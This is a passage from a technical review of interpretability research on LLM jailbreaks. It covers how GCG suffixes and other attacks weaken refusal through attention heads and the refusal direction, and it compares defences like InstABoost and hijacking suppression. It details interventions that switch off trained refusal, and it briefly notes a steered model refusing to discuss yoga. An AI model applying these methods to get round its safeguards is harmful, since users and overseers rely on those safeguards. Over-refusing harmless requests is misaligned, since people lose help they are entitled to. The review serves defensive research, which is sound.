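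Some evidence suggests that real suffixes do counteract refusal. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) studies attention sinks, which are tokens, such as punctuation, that receive a disproportionate share of attention. It reports that suffix tokens tend to become sinks and that their contributions weaken the refusal signal over successive layers. Reducing the influence of these sinks lowered attack success by up to 84%. Kobayashi and colleagues found that heavily attended separators contributed little in BERT, so sinks in a suffix seem either to behave differently or to have small effects that accumulate.

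### How strongly GCG suffixes dominate

Ben-Tov and colleagues first compared two suffixes for a request about building a bomb. The attack failed with a row of exclamation marks but succeeded with a GCG suffix. In the successful attack, the request's score fell gradually toward zero after layer 7, and the suffix dominated the output from about layer 15 onward.

They then tested 30 harmful requests, averaging the scores over the upper half of the layers. They compared 100 GCG suffixes with random text, historical facts, formatting instructions and two kinds of forceful instruction. One kind told the model to start with something harmless, such as a greeting. The other demanded an affirmative start and full cooperation, making it a simple handwritten jailbreak. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as any other kind, and the request's influence nearly vanished in successful attacks.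 GCG suffixes also stood out from the more dominant suffixes the researchers found for harmless instructions.

With GCG suffixes, the template tokens must have lost influence along with the request. The request and suffix together accounted for a larger share of the output than with other suffixes, and all scores sum to 1, so less was left for the template.

Some suffixes from failed GCG attacks contributed a great deal to the template tokens and others didn't, so a suffix can dominate these tokens without getting the model to comply.

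The handwritten jailbreak had a fairly high dominance score, but well below GCG's. Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't block or restore its path. The layout argument still applies to it, because handwritten text at the end of a user's message can change the first word of the reply only through the template tokens. The argument doesn't apply to a jailbreak that surrounds the request with a story, because text before the request can also change the vectors of the request's own tokens.

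*Beyond Suffixes* indicates that this difference matters. When its researchers placed GCG's tokens before the request in attacks on Llama, the jailbreaks succeeded even though most layers still gave more attention to the request than to the adversarial tokens. Only the earlier layers did the opposite. The adversarial tokens may have already changed how the model represented the request, so that attending to it no longer triggered a refusal. The researchers measured raw attention weights from the tokens of the target reply, so their results aren't directly comparable with dominance scores. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every GCG jailbreak must draw attention away from the request.

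Different attacks could still have a similar effect inside the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) compared several kinds of jailbreak and found evidence that the effective ones noticeably reduce how harmful a prompt appears in the model's internal activity. A suffix might do this by drawing the model's attention away from the request, and a story by changing how the model represents the request.

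### Dominance and universality

If dominance helps a suffix work, suffixes with higher dominance scores should work on more requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with 350 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2. They averaged each suffix's dominance score over a set of requests, then calculated the Spearman correlation between these averages and the suffixes' universality. This correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no consistent relation.

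The correlation was strongest in layers 18 to 21 and absent in the initial and final layers. In layer 20 it was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). Picking the best layer tends to exaggerate a correlation, but the researchers chose the layer using ten requests and found similar values for twenty others. They report similar results for Qwen2.5.

A correlation of 0.55 means that differences in the dominance ranking account for roughly 30% of the variation in the universality ranking, since 0.55 squared is about 0.30. What the suffix contributes may explain some of the rest. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) found that a suffix transfers better the more strongly it pushes the model away from the refusal direction, while similarity in meaning between prompts only weakly predicted transfer. Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured each suffix's contribution along a fixed direction, the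 average difference between successful and failed attacks, and again found a correlation with universality.

Scoring the suffixes on a single request chosen at random gave much the same pattern, so the score seems to depend largely on the suffix itself.

A universal suffix succeeds more often by definition, so its high average dominance score might only reflect the high scores of successful attacks. To rule this out, Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model refused, and more universal suffixes still had higher dominance scores. The result also confirms that dominance isn't enough for a jailbreak, since these suffixes dominated the template tokens and the model refused anyway. The request must matter too, perhaps because some requests produce a stronger refusal signal.

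### The request loses influence, not a written rule

In Gemma 2, then, a GCG suffix needs its path to the template tokens, and what arrives there is enough to produce a jailbreak in most cases. This is much stronger evidence than a fall in attention weights, because the researchers changed the path and observed the effect on the reply. However, the knockout and patching results are limited to this one small model, although the correlation extends to Qwen2.5. Llama 3.1 might be a harder case, since suffixes that GCG optimised on one request worked on only 2% of requests there on average, compared with 11% for Gemma 2 and 35% for Qwen2.5.

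The text that lost influence in these experiments was the harmful request, so the results don't show that a written safety rule loses attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues mention no system prompt, and the model refused these requests because of its training. Gemma 2 also has no separate place for a system prompt. According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, the format has only two roles, user and model, and developers should put system-level instructions in the prompt itself.

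The same methods could test a written rule, such as an instruction at the start of the user's message to answer only in French. A researcher could calculate separate dominance scores for the rule and the request. If a suffix made the model answer in English, patching only the rule's contribution back to its normal level would show whether the model broke the rule because that contribution had dropped. If the model still answered in English, something else in the prompt was probably overriding the rule.

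## Attention heads that carry refusal, and what attacks do to them

A safety-trained model can refuse a request without a written rule, but it still needs attention to do so, because only attention heads can carry information about the request to the template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked every head at once when they cut the path from a GCG suffix to these tokens. Other researchers have tried to find the individual heads that make a model refuse harmful requests.

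Heads that carry refusal can also attend to text outside the request. When a reasoning model answers without reasoning first, the text contains an empty section where the reasoning would go. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports heads that attend strongly to this section when the request is harmful, and most of the influential ones are in the lower layers. Interventions on these heads confirmed that they help the model refuse, even though the section contains no rule or harmful words.

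### The refusal direction

Most searches for refusal heads start from the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, recorded the residual stream at the template tokens in every layer, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean vector on harmful instructions) − (mean vector on harmless instructions)

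This gives one candidate for each combination of layer and template token. The researchers tested the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

To test the direction, they first erased it. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the erasure replaces every vector x in the model with

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Erasing the direction r̂ = (0, 1) from the vector (3, 5), for example, leaves (3, 0). The researchers did this at every token and layer in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they refused far fewer after the direction was erased. Adding r to the vectors made the models refuse harmless instructions. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

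A written safety rule may still have some force after trained refusal has largely gone. Arditi and colleagues built the erasure permanently into the models' weights and tested them on 159 harmful requests. Without a system prompt, the altered Llama 2-7B complied with 79.9% of them. With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, it complied with only 22.6%. Qwen 7B, which has a minimal system prompt, complied with 74.8% without the prompt and 79.2% with it. But further analysis suggested that the wording of the prompts doesn't fully explain the difference between the models, and the two model families may respond differently to system prompts.

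In their suffix experiment on Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues also found that as the main refusal heads' attention shifted from the request to the adversarial suffix, the heads' output along the refusal direction fell. Attention suppression predicts this drop, but a head's output also depends on what it copies from the suffix, so the lost attention may account for only part of it.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

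A difference between two averages is a rough summary. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who used optimisation instead of averaging and found a refusal subspace, a set of several directions that controls refusal better than one direction does.

The averages also mix the recognition of harm with refusal, because a model mostly refuses the instructions it recognises as harmful. Kumar and Ahuja cite causal evidence from Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In another study they cite, the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

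*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar split using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's vectors into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. When a jailbreak succeeded, the features linked to refusal became much less active in both models tested, while the features linked to harm behaved differently in each. A head's push towards refusal can therefore weaken even though the model still represents the harm.

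### Searching for safety-critical heads

Removing an attention head can show whether refusal depends on it. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) introduced a score for this called Ships. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), the score measures how much removing one head lowers the probability of refusal, averaged over harmful requests. Because one head can compensate for the loss of another, the 2024 study also used a procedure called Sahara to build groups of heads. Sahara adds one head at a time, choosing whichever increases the effect most. Removing the selected heads substantially weakened refusal in Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The important heads were few and unevenly spread, and the most important one in Llama 2-7B was head 26 in layer 2.

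Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by their output **o** at the last token of the prompt:

score = |**o** · r| / ‖r‖

Llama 3-8B has 1,024 attention heads. With the 50 highest-scoring heads removed, it answered a request that it had refused before. In Llama 2-7B, the same few heads ranked near the top for all 50 harmful prompts in the test, and most of the top heads were in the middle and upper layers.

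Removing many heads can also damage a model in ways that look like caution. With 200 heads removed, 46% of Qwen-7B's replies began by apologising for not understanding the question. Huang and colleagues attribute these apologies to confusion rather than recovered safety.

They then compared plain harmful prompts with jailbreaks. The combined score of the top eight heads was lower under every attack they tested on Llama 2, and different attacks weakened different heads. But the vertical bars in the formula discard the sign. The score falls when a head's output along r shrinks, but a head whose output changes from 2 to −2 keeps its score, although it now pushes against refusal. One attack raised the score of a head in layer 16, and the score alone doesn't show whether that head was pushing toward refusal or against it.

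### Tracing the refusal direction back to early heads

Yin and colleagues looked for attention heads whose contribution changes when an attack succeeds. The refusal direction they used comes from a middle layer (layer 12 in Llama 3-8B and layer 14 in Llama 2-7B), so they first had to work out which outputs in earlier layers would lead to activity along it.

They relied on a basic property of matrices. If a matrix W turns x into Wx, then

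(Wx) · r = x · (Wᵀr)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Wᵀr therefore gives the direction to look for in the input. Suppose a head produces an internal result (a, b), its output matrix turns this into (a + b, 2a − b), and the refusal direction is (0, 1). The head then adds 2a − b along the refusal direction, so the traced direction inside the head is (2, −1). A second multiplication carries this direction back to the vectors that the head reads. Adding up these directions over all the heads in a layer gives a direction for the layer before, and the procedure repeats down to the first layer.

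A head's score for a prompt is the dot product of the head's traced direction and its internal result at the end of the prompt. Unlike Huang and colleagues' score, this score keeps the sign of the dot product.

The tracing ignores feed-forward blocks and normalisation, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The published procedure also sums only routes that pass through a head in every layer, so it omits the most direct route, in which an early head's output reaches the middle layer through the residual stream without passing through another head. The scores in the earliest layers may therefore miss much of what those heads do.

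### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

Yin and colleagues compared each head's scores on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successful attacks. For each pair of conditions, they measured how much the two distributions overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. They kept heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmless and harmful requests, meaning that the head responds to harm. Among these, a head counts as stable if its scores under attack overlap by more than 0.5 with its scores on plain harmful requests. The rest changed under attack, some downwards and some upwards:

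| | Llama 3-8B | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Stable under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Lower scores under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Higher scores under attack | 17 | 19 |

The paper calls the heads with lower scores Adversarially Compromised Heads and those with higher scores Safety-Aligned Heads. A successful attack therefore leaves some heads responding to the harmful request at least as strongly as before. More than 60% of the compromised heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the safety-aligned heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12.

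The number of heads in each group depends heavily on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.4, seven heads count as suppressed in Llama 3 and eight in Llama 2. At 0.6, the numbers are 45 and 40. Yin and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold across this range, but neither model has a natural boundary at about 20 heads.

The persistent heads help maintain some of the activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers. In Llama 2, the average size of this activity fell 44% under attack, from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222. Suppressing the persistent heads lowered it by a further 18%, to 0.181. In Llama 3, the corresponding falls were 28% and 14%. These averages ignore sign too, so strong activity against refusal would count as surviving activity.

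The study kept only successful attacks, so its classification compares them with plain requests and not with failed attacks. If failed attacks lowered the same heads' scores by the same amount, the drop would be a response to attack text in general and wouldn't explain why some attacks succeed.

### Pushing eight heads away from refusal

Yin and colleagues tested the suppressed heads by altering them on plain harmful requests, with no attack in the prompt. At the end of the prompt, they changed each chosen head's internal result **o** to

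**o** − 0.8 **v**

where **v** is the head's traced direction. These are the resulting rates of harmful compliance:

| Heads altered | Llama 3-8B | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
| 8 suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All suppressed heads | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| 21 or 20 random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

The switch from refusing to complying could be abrupt. In one example, Llama 3 still refused to write a program for creating TikTok accounts in bulk when four attention heads were altered, but wrote it when five were.

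The paper calls this ablation, which usually means removing a head's contribution. But the intervention subtracts the same vector whatever the head was contributing, and it leaves the attention weights unchanged. In the earlier example, the traced direction is (2, −1), whose squared length is 5. Subtracting 0.8 times this vector lowers the head's score by 4, so a head that scored 1 ends up at −3 and now pushes against refusal instead of just no longer supporting it.

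The experiment therefore shows that a few heads can prevent a refusal if their outputs push against it strongly enough. It doesn't show that taking attention away from the request would have the same effect. Yin and colleagues call this a sufficient route to a jailbreak and don't claim that real attacks use only this route.

The random heads make general damage an unlikely explanation, but they may not be a close match for the refusal heads. The length of **v** varies between heads, so the same formula may have subtracted less from the random ones. Changes in the first few layers also have more later layers to spread through. A stricter control would use random heads from the same layers as the refusal heads and subtract vectors of the same length.

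### Lost attention or an opposing contribution

To find out why the scores fall, Yin and colleagues split each head's score among the tokens of the prompt. The contribution of token *k* is

zₖ = aₖ × (pₖ − μ) / σ

where aₖ is the attention weight, pₖ measures how far the content copied from the token points along the traced direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on harmless prompts. The attention weights sum to 1, so the contributions add up to the head's standardised score.

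Under attack, the words of the harmful request make a similar median contribution to both groups of heads, within 0.15 of zero. The difference comes from the words the attacker added, whose median contribution is about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the persistent ones. These figures support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that the attack text drives the suppression, but they don't show how.

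A negative contribution sounds like cancellation, with the attack text pushing against refusal. But because the formula subtracts μ, neutral text can also have a negative contribution. Suppose the attack text takes 0.9 of a head's attention, and σ is 0.6:

| | Mean on harmless prompts (μ) | Content copied from attack text (p) | Standardised contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × (0 − 1) / 0.6 = −1.5 |
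| Opposing text | 0 | −1 | 0.9 × (−1 − 0) / 0.6 = −1.5 |

In the first row, the attack text adds nothing along the traced direction and only takes up attention that would normally go to words with a positive contribution, which amounts to attention suppression. In the second row, the attack text adds an opposing vector. The standardised figure is the same in both cases, so the raw values are needed to tell them apart.

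In one of the paper's examples, the scores for a suppressed head in the first layer of Llama 2 peak at around 0.3 on plain harmful requests and around −0.2 under attack. If these are raw scores, lost attention can't fully explain the change, because shrinking a positive contribution never makes it negative. At least some tokens must be pushing the score below zero.

The request may well have lost attention too. Yin and colleagues chose these heads because they respond to plain harmful requests, yet under attack the request's own words contribute almost nothing in either the persistent or the suppressed heads. Hu and colleagues' finding that attack text takes attention away from the request would explain this. The attack text could then both displace the request and supply content that opposes refusal in the same head.

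Deleting only the opposing contributions after softmax, much like the test proposed above for GCG suffixes, would help to separate the two.

### Heads that compete with refusal

The accounts so far concern heads that normally help a model refuse. A jailbreak might instead leave those heads unaffected and strengthen others that make answering more likely.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a prefilling attack that moves an affirmative phrase from the end of the user's message to the start of the reply. They looked for heads that behave differently depending on where the phrase is, then set each head's output to zero during the attack. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often, because the head then seemed to help the model continue the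 text it had been given.

In Llama 2-7B, the attack worked on 16.0% of AdvBench requests. This is what happened when they altered three heads of each kind:

| Heads | Output set to zero | Output multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34.0% | 4.4% |
| Continuation | 11.2% | 64.2% |
| Random | 15.6% | – |

The first column partly follows from the definitions, since the researchers sorted the heads by what happened when they zeroed them. Multiplying the outputs is a more independent test, and it gave the expected opposite results. (The paper's description of the first step, which identified the heads, is inconsistent. It describes copying activity from the jailbreak into the refused prompt but interprets the score as if the copying went the other way.)

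Deng and colleagues also found that safety heads have different functions in different models. They asked each model whether a request was harmful, where "Yes" meant the model had recognised the harm. Zeroing Llama 2's safety heads cut its detection rate from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing them left the rate at 97.1%, while multiplying their outputs by five lowered it to 44.6%, apparently because the amplified heads made the model reject the prompt instead of answering the question. They conclude that the heads help Llama 2 recognise harm, whereas in Qwen2.5 they mainly carry out the refusal.

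This account resembles cancellation more than attention suppression, because the safety heads can keep working and still be outweighed. But Deng and colleagues altered what the heads contribute and did not track where their attention went. They also tested only one type of attack, which places an affirmative phrase after the template tokens. A GCG suffix comes before those tokens, so it may work differently.

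### A refusal head at full strength

He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, covered seven types of attack and five models. They scored each head by how much it directly favours a refusal word such as "Sorry" over an affirmative word such as "Sure". In Llama 2-7B, head 14 in layer 21 did most to produce refusals and head 4 in layer 26 did most to produce affirmative replies. They scaled both heads so that 1 is the refusal head's normal level on harmful requests and the affirmation head's normal level on harmless ones:

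| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (request presented as code) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| ReNeLLM (request nested in another task) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| GPTFuzz (automated variations on written jailbreaks) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

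He and colleagues conclude that all attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmative ones. In this model, however, GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head at full strength, as they acknowledge for GCG. (The paper's text gives DeepInception's refusal value as 0.9997, but the table gives 0.0997, which fits the surrounding argument.) GCG seems to add an affirmative signal that competes with an intact refusal signal, while DeepInception looks much more like suppression.

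The activity of two heads doesn't determine whether a model refuses, though. GCG and PAIR have almost identical values in the table, but when He and colleagues decoded the models' internal vectors into words, a GCG example ended with "Sure" ranked highest, while a PAIR example ended with refusal words ranked highest. In an AutoDAN example, a measurement taken only at the first word would have recorded a refusal, because the refusal head was active at first and Llama 2 began by refusing. The head then became inactive and the model answered.

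GCG's result also seems to conflict with the Qwen 1.8B experiment, in which an adversarial suffix reduced the output of the main refusal heads. But JailbreakScope used a different model, and its figure comes from a single head in layer 21. A suffix could weaken many earlier heads without affecting that one.

### Why studies find different heads

These studies agree that refusal depends unusually heavily on a small share of heads, but not on which ones. All five examined Llama 2-7B:

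| Study | Basis for choosing heads | Heads or layers in Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* | Effect of removing the head | Layer 2, head 26 |
| Huang and colleagues | Size of output along the refusal direction | Mostly middle and upper layers, including 12 and 16 |
| Yin and colleagues | Fall in traced score under attack | Mostly layers 0 to 3 |
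| Deng and colleagues | Effect on a prefilling attack | Mostly layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 |
| He and colleagues | Direct effect on "Sorry" and "Sure" | Layers 21 and 26 |

Much of the disagreement over which heads carry refusal comes from the methods used to find them. A score based on the words "Sorry" and "Sure" favours late heads, because earlier layers mostly prepare information that later layers turn into words. Removing heads one at a time can also identify early ones, because later computation may depend on an early head even if that head never pushes directly towards a refusal. The lists may therefore describe different stages of one process. They can't all be the only set of safety heads, and evidence that an attack suppresses the heads on one list doesn't show that it suppresses those on another.

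Removing a head may also be a poor way to predict what happens when an attack misdirects it. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) report that models kept refusing after certain heads that attend to the system prompt were removed, but often complied when an attack redirected attention in the layers containing those heads.

### Restoring refusal with a few small changes

Kumar and Ahuja doubt that a single explanation fits every jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, looks for the smallest set of internal changes that makes a model refuse one particular jailbreak prompt. It uses the features of a sparse autoencoder and works as follows:

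1. Run the original request, which the model refuses, and the jailbreak version, which it answers.
2. Pair up the tokens of the two prompts, repeating or skipping tokens of the original where the lengths differ.
3. For every token and feature in the jailbreak, estimate how far copying in the original's value would move the probabilities for the first word of the reply towards those of the refusal.
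4. Make the most effective change, recalculate the estimates and repeat.

Each change affects one feature at one token. In Llama 3.1-8B, Kumar and Ahuja needed six changes on average to restore refusal, while earlier methods adapted to the same task generally failed even after 20. Part of the advantage comes from recalculating after each change, since two changes that help separately may be redundant together.

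The useful changes are mostly in the user's message in earlier layers, and almost all at punctuation and template tokens in later ones. This is expected if heads carry information from the message to the end of the prompt over successive layers. But the user's message in a jailbreak includes the attacker's words, so a repair in an early layer may undo something in the attack text rather than in the request itself.

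LOCA also searches a very large number of token-feature combinations, so it might find six changes that trigger a refusal even when nothing has gone wrong, much as adding the refusal direction made a model refuse to discuss yoga. Running the same search on harmless stories, with a refused request as the reference, would show how often that happens. If harmless stories needed many more changes than jailbreaks did, it would be much more plausible that the six changes repair what the attack disrupted.

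## Whether putting attention back restores the rule

If a jailbreak works by taking attention away from a rule, putting the attention back should make the model follow the rule again. Several defences try something like this, so their results also test the explanation. The test is imperfect because extra attention might also restore a rule that failed for another reason, by making it strong enough to outweigh whatever opposes it.

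### Adding a constant to the rule's logits

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* presents InstABoost, a method that directly increases the attention weight on a written instruction. While the model writes its reply, InstABoost adds a constant B to the attention logit of every instruction token, in every head and layer. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, this multiplies each instruction token's weight by e^B relative to tokens outside the instruction. The method doesn't change the prompt or the model's trained parameters.

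The theory behind the method uses the hand-built reasoner from Logicbreaks, and two of the researchers worked on both papers. Suppose that *m* rules from the instruction and *k* other rows apply at some step. Without a boost, all of them have a logit of 0, so each gets a weight of 1/(*m* + *k*). With the boost, the weights are:

- e^B / (*m*e^B + *k*) for each instruction rule
- 1 / (*m*e^B + *k*) for each other row

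Now suppose the attacker tries to erase a known fact with a row that contains −κ in that fact's position. The row subtracts κ times its weight. The boost has made its weight smaller, so to subtract as much as before, κ has to grow by a factor of

(*m*e^B + *k*) / (*m* + *k*)

With one instruction rule, four other rows and B = 2, the factor is (7.39 + 4) / 5, or 2.28. The same factor applies when the attacker uses a row to try to force in a fact that no rule supports.

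The factor shrinks as the number of competing rows grows. With a hundred other rows, it is only 107.39 / 101, or 1.06. Each reasoning step adds another row for the current state, so boosting helps less in long texts.

Rule cancellation works differently, although the paper's informal summary gives one factor for all three kinds of failure. A cancelling row has to offset a rule that now counts e^B times as much, so offsetting it completely takes κ = e^B, or 7.39 when B = 2. In the earlier recipe example, the attacker cancelled D → E by adding D → −E and restating the known facts. Treating the recipes as the instruction and boosting them gives:

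| | B = 0 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on D → E | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Weight on D → −E | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Head's output for E | 0 | 0.36 |

The head again supports E, even though something other than lost attention had stopped the rule. So even if boosting attention to the rule stops a jailbreak, the jailbreak may not have drawn attention away from the rule.

### What a large boost costs

Boosting also weakens harmless rows, including details from the user that the model needs for its answer. In the theory, the reasoner multiplies the head's output by a fixed scale, then treats a total of at least 2/3 as a yes and a total of at most 1/3 as a no. Suppose the scale is 5, with one instruction rule and four other rows as before. A conclusion that depends on a single rule from the user then gets:

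| B | Total for the conclusion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Accepted |
| 1 | 0.74 | Accepted |
| 2 | 0.44 | Not guaranteed |
| 3 | 0.21 | Lost |

A chat model with the same problem might follow an instruction to answer in French but lose track of the question.

The theory also requires B to be smaller than λ, the penalty for each missing premise. With a larger B, an instruction rule that lacks one premise would outscore every applicable row from the user. For example, under the earlier rule to refuse hazardous requests from anyone who isn't an admin, a boost above λ could make the model refuse an admin too.

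The researchers checked the theory on a trained one-layer reasoner, using the constructed suffixes from Logicbreaks. As B increased, fact amnesia and rule suppression needed more copies of the attacking row. Accuracy on problems without an attack fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at B = 2.5. The boost makes these attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, since an attacker can keep adding copies. The researchers didn't test suffixes that an optimiser had tuned against the boosted model.

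### Three ways to raise attention on an instruction

Two earlier methods, PASTA and SpotLight, also move attention to an instruction. PASTA works only in selected heads, where it multiplies the weight of everything outside the instruction by a small number (0.01 in these tests) and then rescales the weights. SpotLight covers all heads but acts only where the instruction's share of attention is below a target.

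The difference matters most in heads that normally ignore the instruction. These are the shares that each method would produce, calculated from the formulas in the InstABoost paper:

| Usual share on the instruction | PASTA, in a selected head | SpotLight, target 0.30 | InstABoost, e^B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

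(SpotLight falls short of its target in the first two rows because softmax rescales the weights after the adjustment.)

A head that gives the instruction 0.1% of its attention may be carrying information from the user's question. SpotLight moves almost a quarter of that head's attention to the instruction, while InstABoost barely changes it. This fits an example in which Llama 3-8B had to sound sad while explaining how it defined art. With SpotLight's target at 0.4, the model described its sadness but didn't explain its definition of art. With InstABoost close to its maximum strength, the model sounded sad and explained its definition. PASTA avoids disturbing unsuitable heads by changing only selected ones, but someone first has to find out which heads to select.

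The researchers compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3-8B. These are average success rates for four groups of tasks:

| Instruction | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express an emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Seek power or wealth | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Complete a sentence without toxicity | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
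| Answer harmful requests | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |

On the toxicity task, which comes closest to testing a safety rule, none of the methods improved on the plain instruction. The differences are within the margin of error of about 0.1. The prompts in this task tend to draw toxic completions, but they don't attack the instruction, so there may have been no lost attention to restore.

### Boosting an instruction to comply

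The score in the last row of the table is the share of answers that are harmful, so a high score does not mean a successful defence against jailbreaks. The instruction tells the model to begin with "Sure" and to answer even if the answer may be harmful. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, judges whether the reply is harmful. The model never gave a harmful answer with the instruction alone, but did so 59.4% of the time after InstABoost strengthened that instruction.

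InstABoost strengthens whatever text it is applied to, so a developer who uses it for safety has to be certain which tokens contain their rules. If the software mistakenly marks part of a user's message as an instruction, the boost will help the user override the model's training.

The result is still good evidence about the mechanism. The text and the trained parameters were the same in both conditions, so moving attention was enough to defeat trained refusal. It is unclear whether the model complied because the instruction gained influence or because the request lost it. Boosting attention to a harmless instruction of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then answered harmful requests too, the request's loss of attention would be enough to explain why it complied.

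The paper also tests latent steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. Steering with a random vector scored 0.825 on the jailbreak tasks, well above InstABoost. If that figure is right, many kinds of disturbance can break refusal in Llama 3-8B, not just changes to attention. But random steering appears only in a summary table, so readers can't compare it with results for individual tasks. The table also contains at least one error: the row for one steering method holds the results of another.

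The obvious experiment would be to put a safety rule in the system prompt, find attacks that make the model break it, and then boost attention to the rule alone. As a control, researchers could boost attention to an unrelated sentence of the same length elsewhere in the system prompt. If only boosting the rule stopped the attacks, the cause would have to be the rule's own influence rather than a general loss of attention to the user's message. Measuring attention to the rule before the boost would show whether the attack had lowered it.

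### Shrinking the suffix's contribution

Ben-Tov and colleagues instead weaken text that has too much influence. Their defence, hijacking suppression, works without identifying which part of a message is an adversarial suffix. It measures what every token of the user's message contributes to the template tokens, in every head and layer, and multiplies the 1% of contributions with the highest attention weights by 0.1.

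They tested it on about 1,500 GCG prompts for each model, roughly 60% of which had worked without the defence. They also measured the quality of ordinary replies with AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
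| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The largest loss on the two quality tests was 2.2 percentage points.

Unlike attention knockout, this method doesn't pass the weight it removes to other tokens. In the earlier dominance-score example, scaling the suffix's contribution of (7, −3) by 0.1 changes the total from (9, 0) to (2.7, 2.7). If the second number is the push towards refusal, it recovers from 0 to 2.7, although the request's contribution is unchanged.

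Most attacks failed without any direct return of attention to the request, so the suffix's own contribution probably matters a lot. The experiment doesn't prove this, because changing the template tokens' vectors in one layer changes their queries in later layers, where heads may then attend to the request again. The top 1% can also include some of the request's tokens. A stricter experiment would shrink only the suffix's contributions and keep all attention weights at their values from the attack.

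### Sharpening attention across the prompt

Hu and colleagues designed Attention Sharpening to counter the loss of attention to harmful requests. It divides the logits of the prompt's tokens by a temperature *T* below 1 before softmax, while keeping the total weight on the prompt the same. This widens the gaps between tokens. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's normally gets 2.7 times as much weight, but with *T* = 0.4 it gets 12.2 times as much.

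Sharpening favours whichever token is already ahead, which may well be part of the attack. Take the earlier softmax example, but let the token with a logit of 2 carry the harmful request instead of a rule. The appended token has a logit of 3, so sharpening does this:

| | Weight on the request | Weight on the appended token |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| *T* = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The request loses two-thirds of its remaining weight. Hu and colleagues recognise this possibility and argue that the defence could still work, because a model that attends almost entirely to the attack text may lose track of the harmful request and not answer it. The attack then fails without the model refusing. We therefore can't tell from a lower success rate whether the request regained attention. Hu and colleagues report attention rates for two other defences, Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM, but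 only attack success and reply quality for sharpening.

They compared all three on jailbreak prompts that had already worked, taken from four attack methods. For reply quality, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older model. The figures are averages over four chat models:

| | No defence | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM | Attention Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
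| Attacks that still succeed | 100% | 48% | 29% | 51% |
| Win rate on ordinary requests | 83.2% | 82.9% | 66.1% | 80.7% |

Token Highlighter did slightly better than sharpening on both measures, although it does not change the attention calculation. Changing attention directly therefore brought no clear gain in protection. Sharpening is faster, though, because it needs no extra passes through the model. Token Highlighter has to compute gradients, and SmoothLLM ran the model on 20 altered copies of each prompt.

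### Detecting an attack without repairing it

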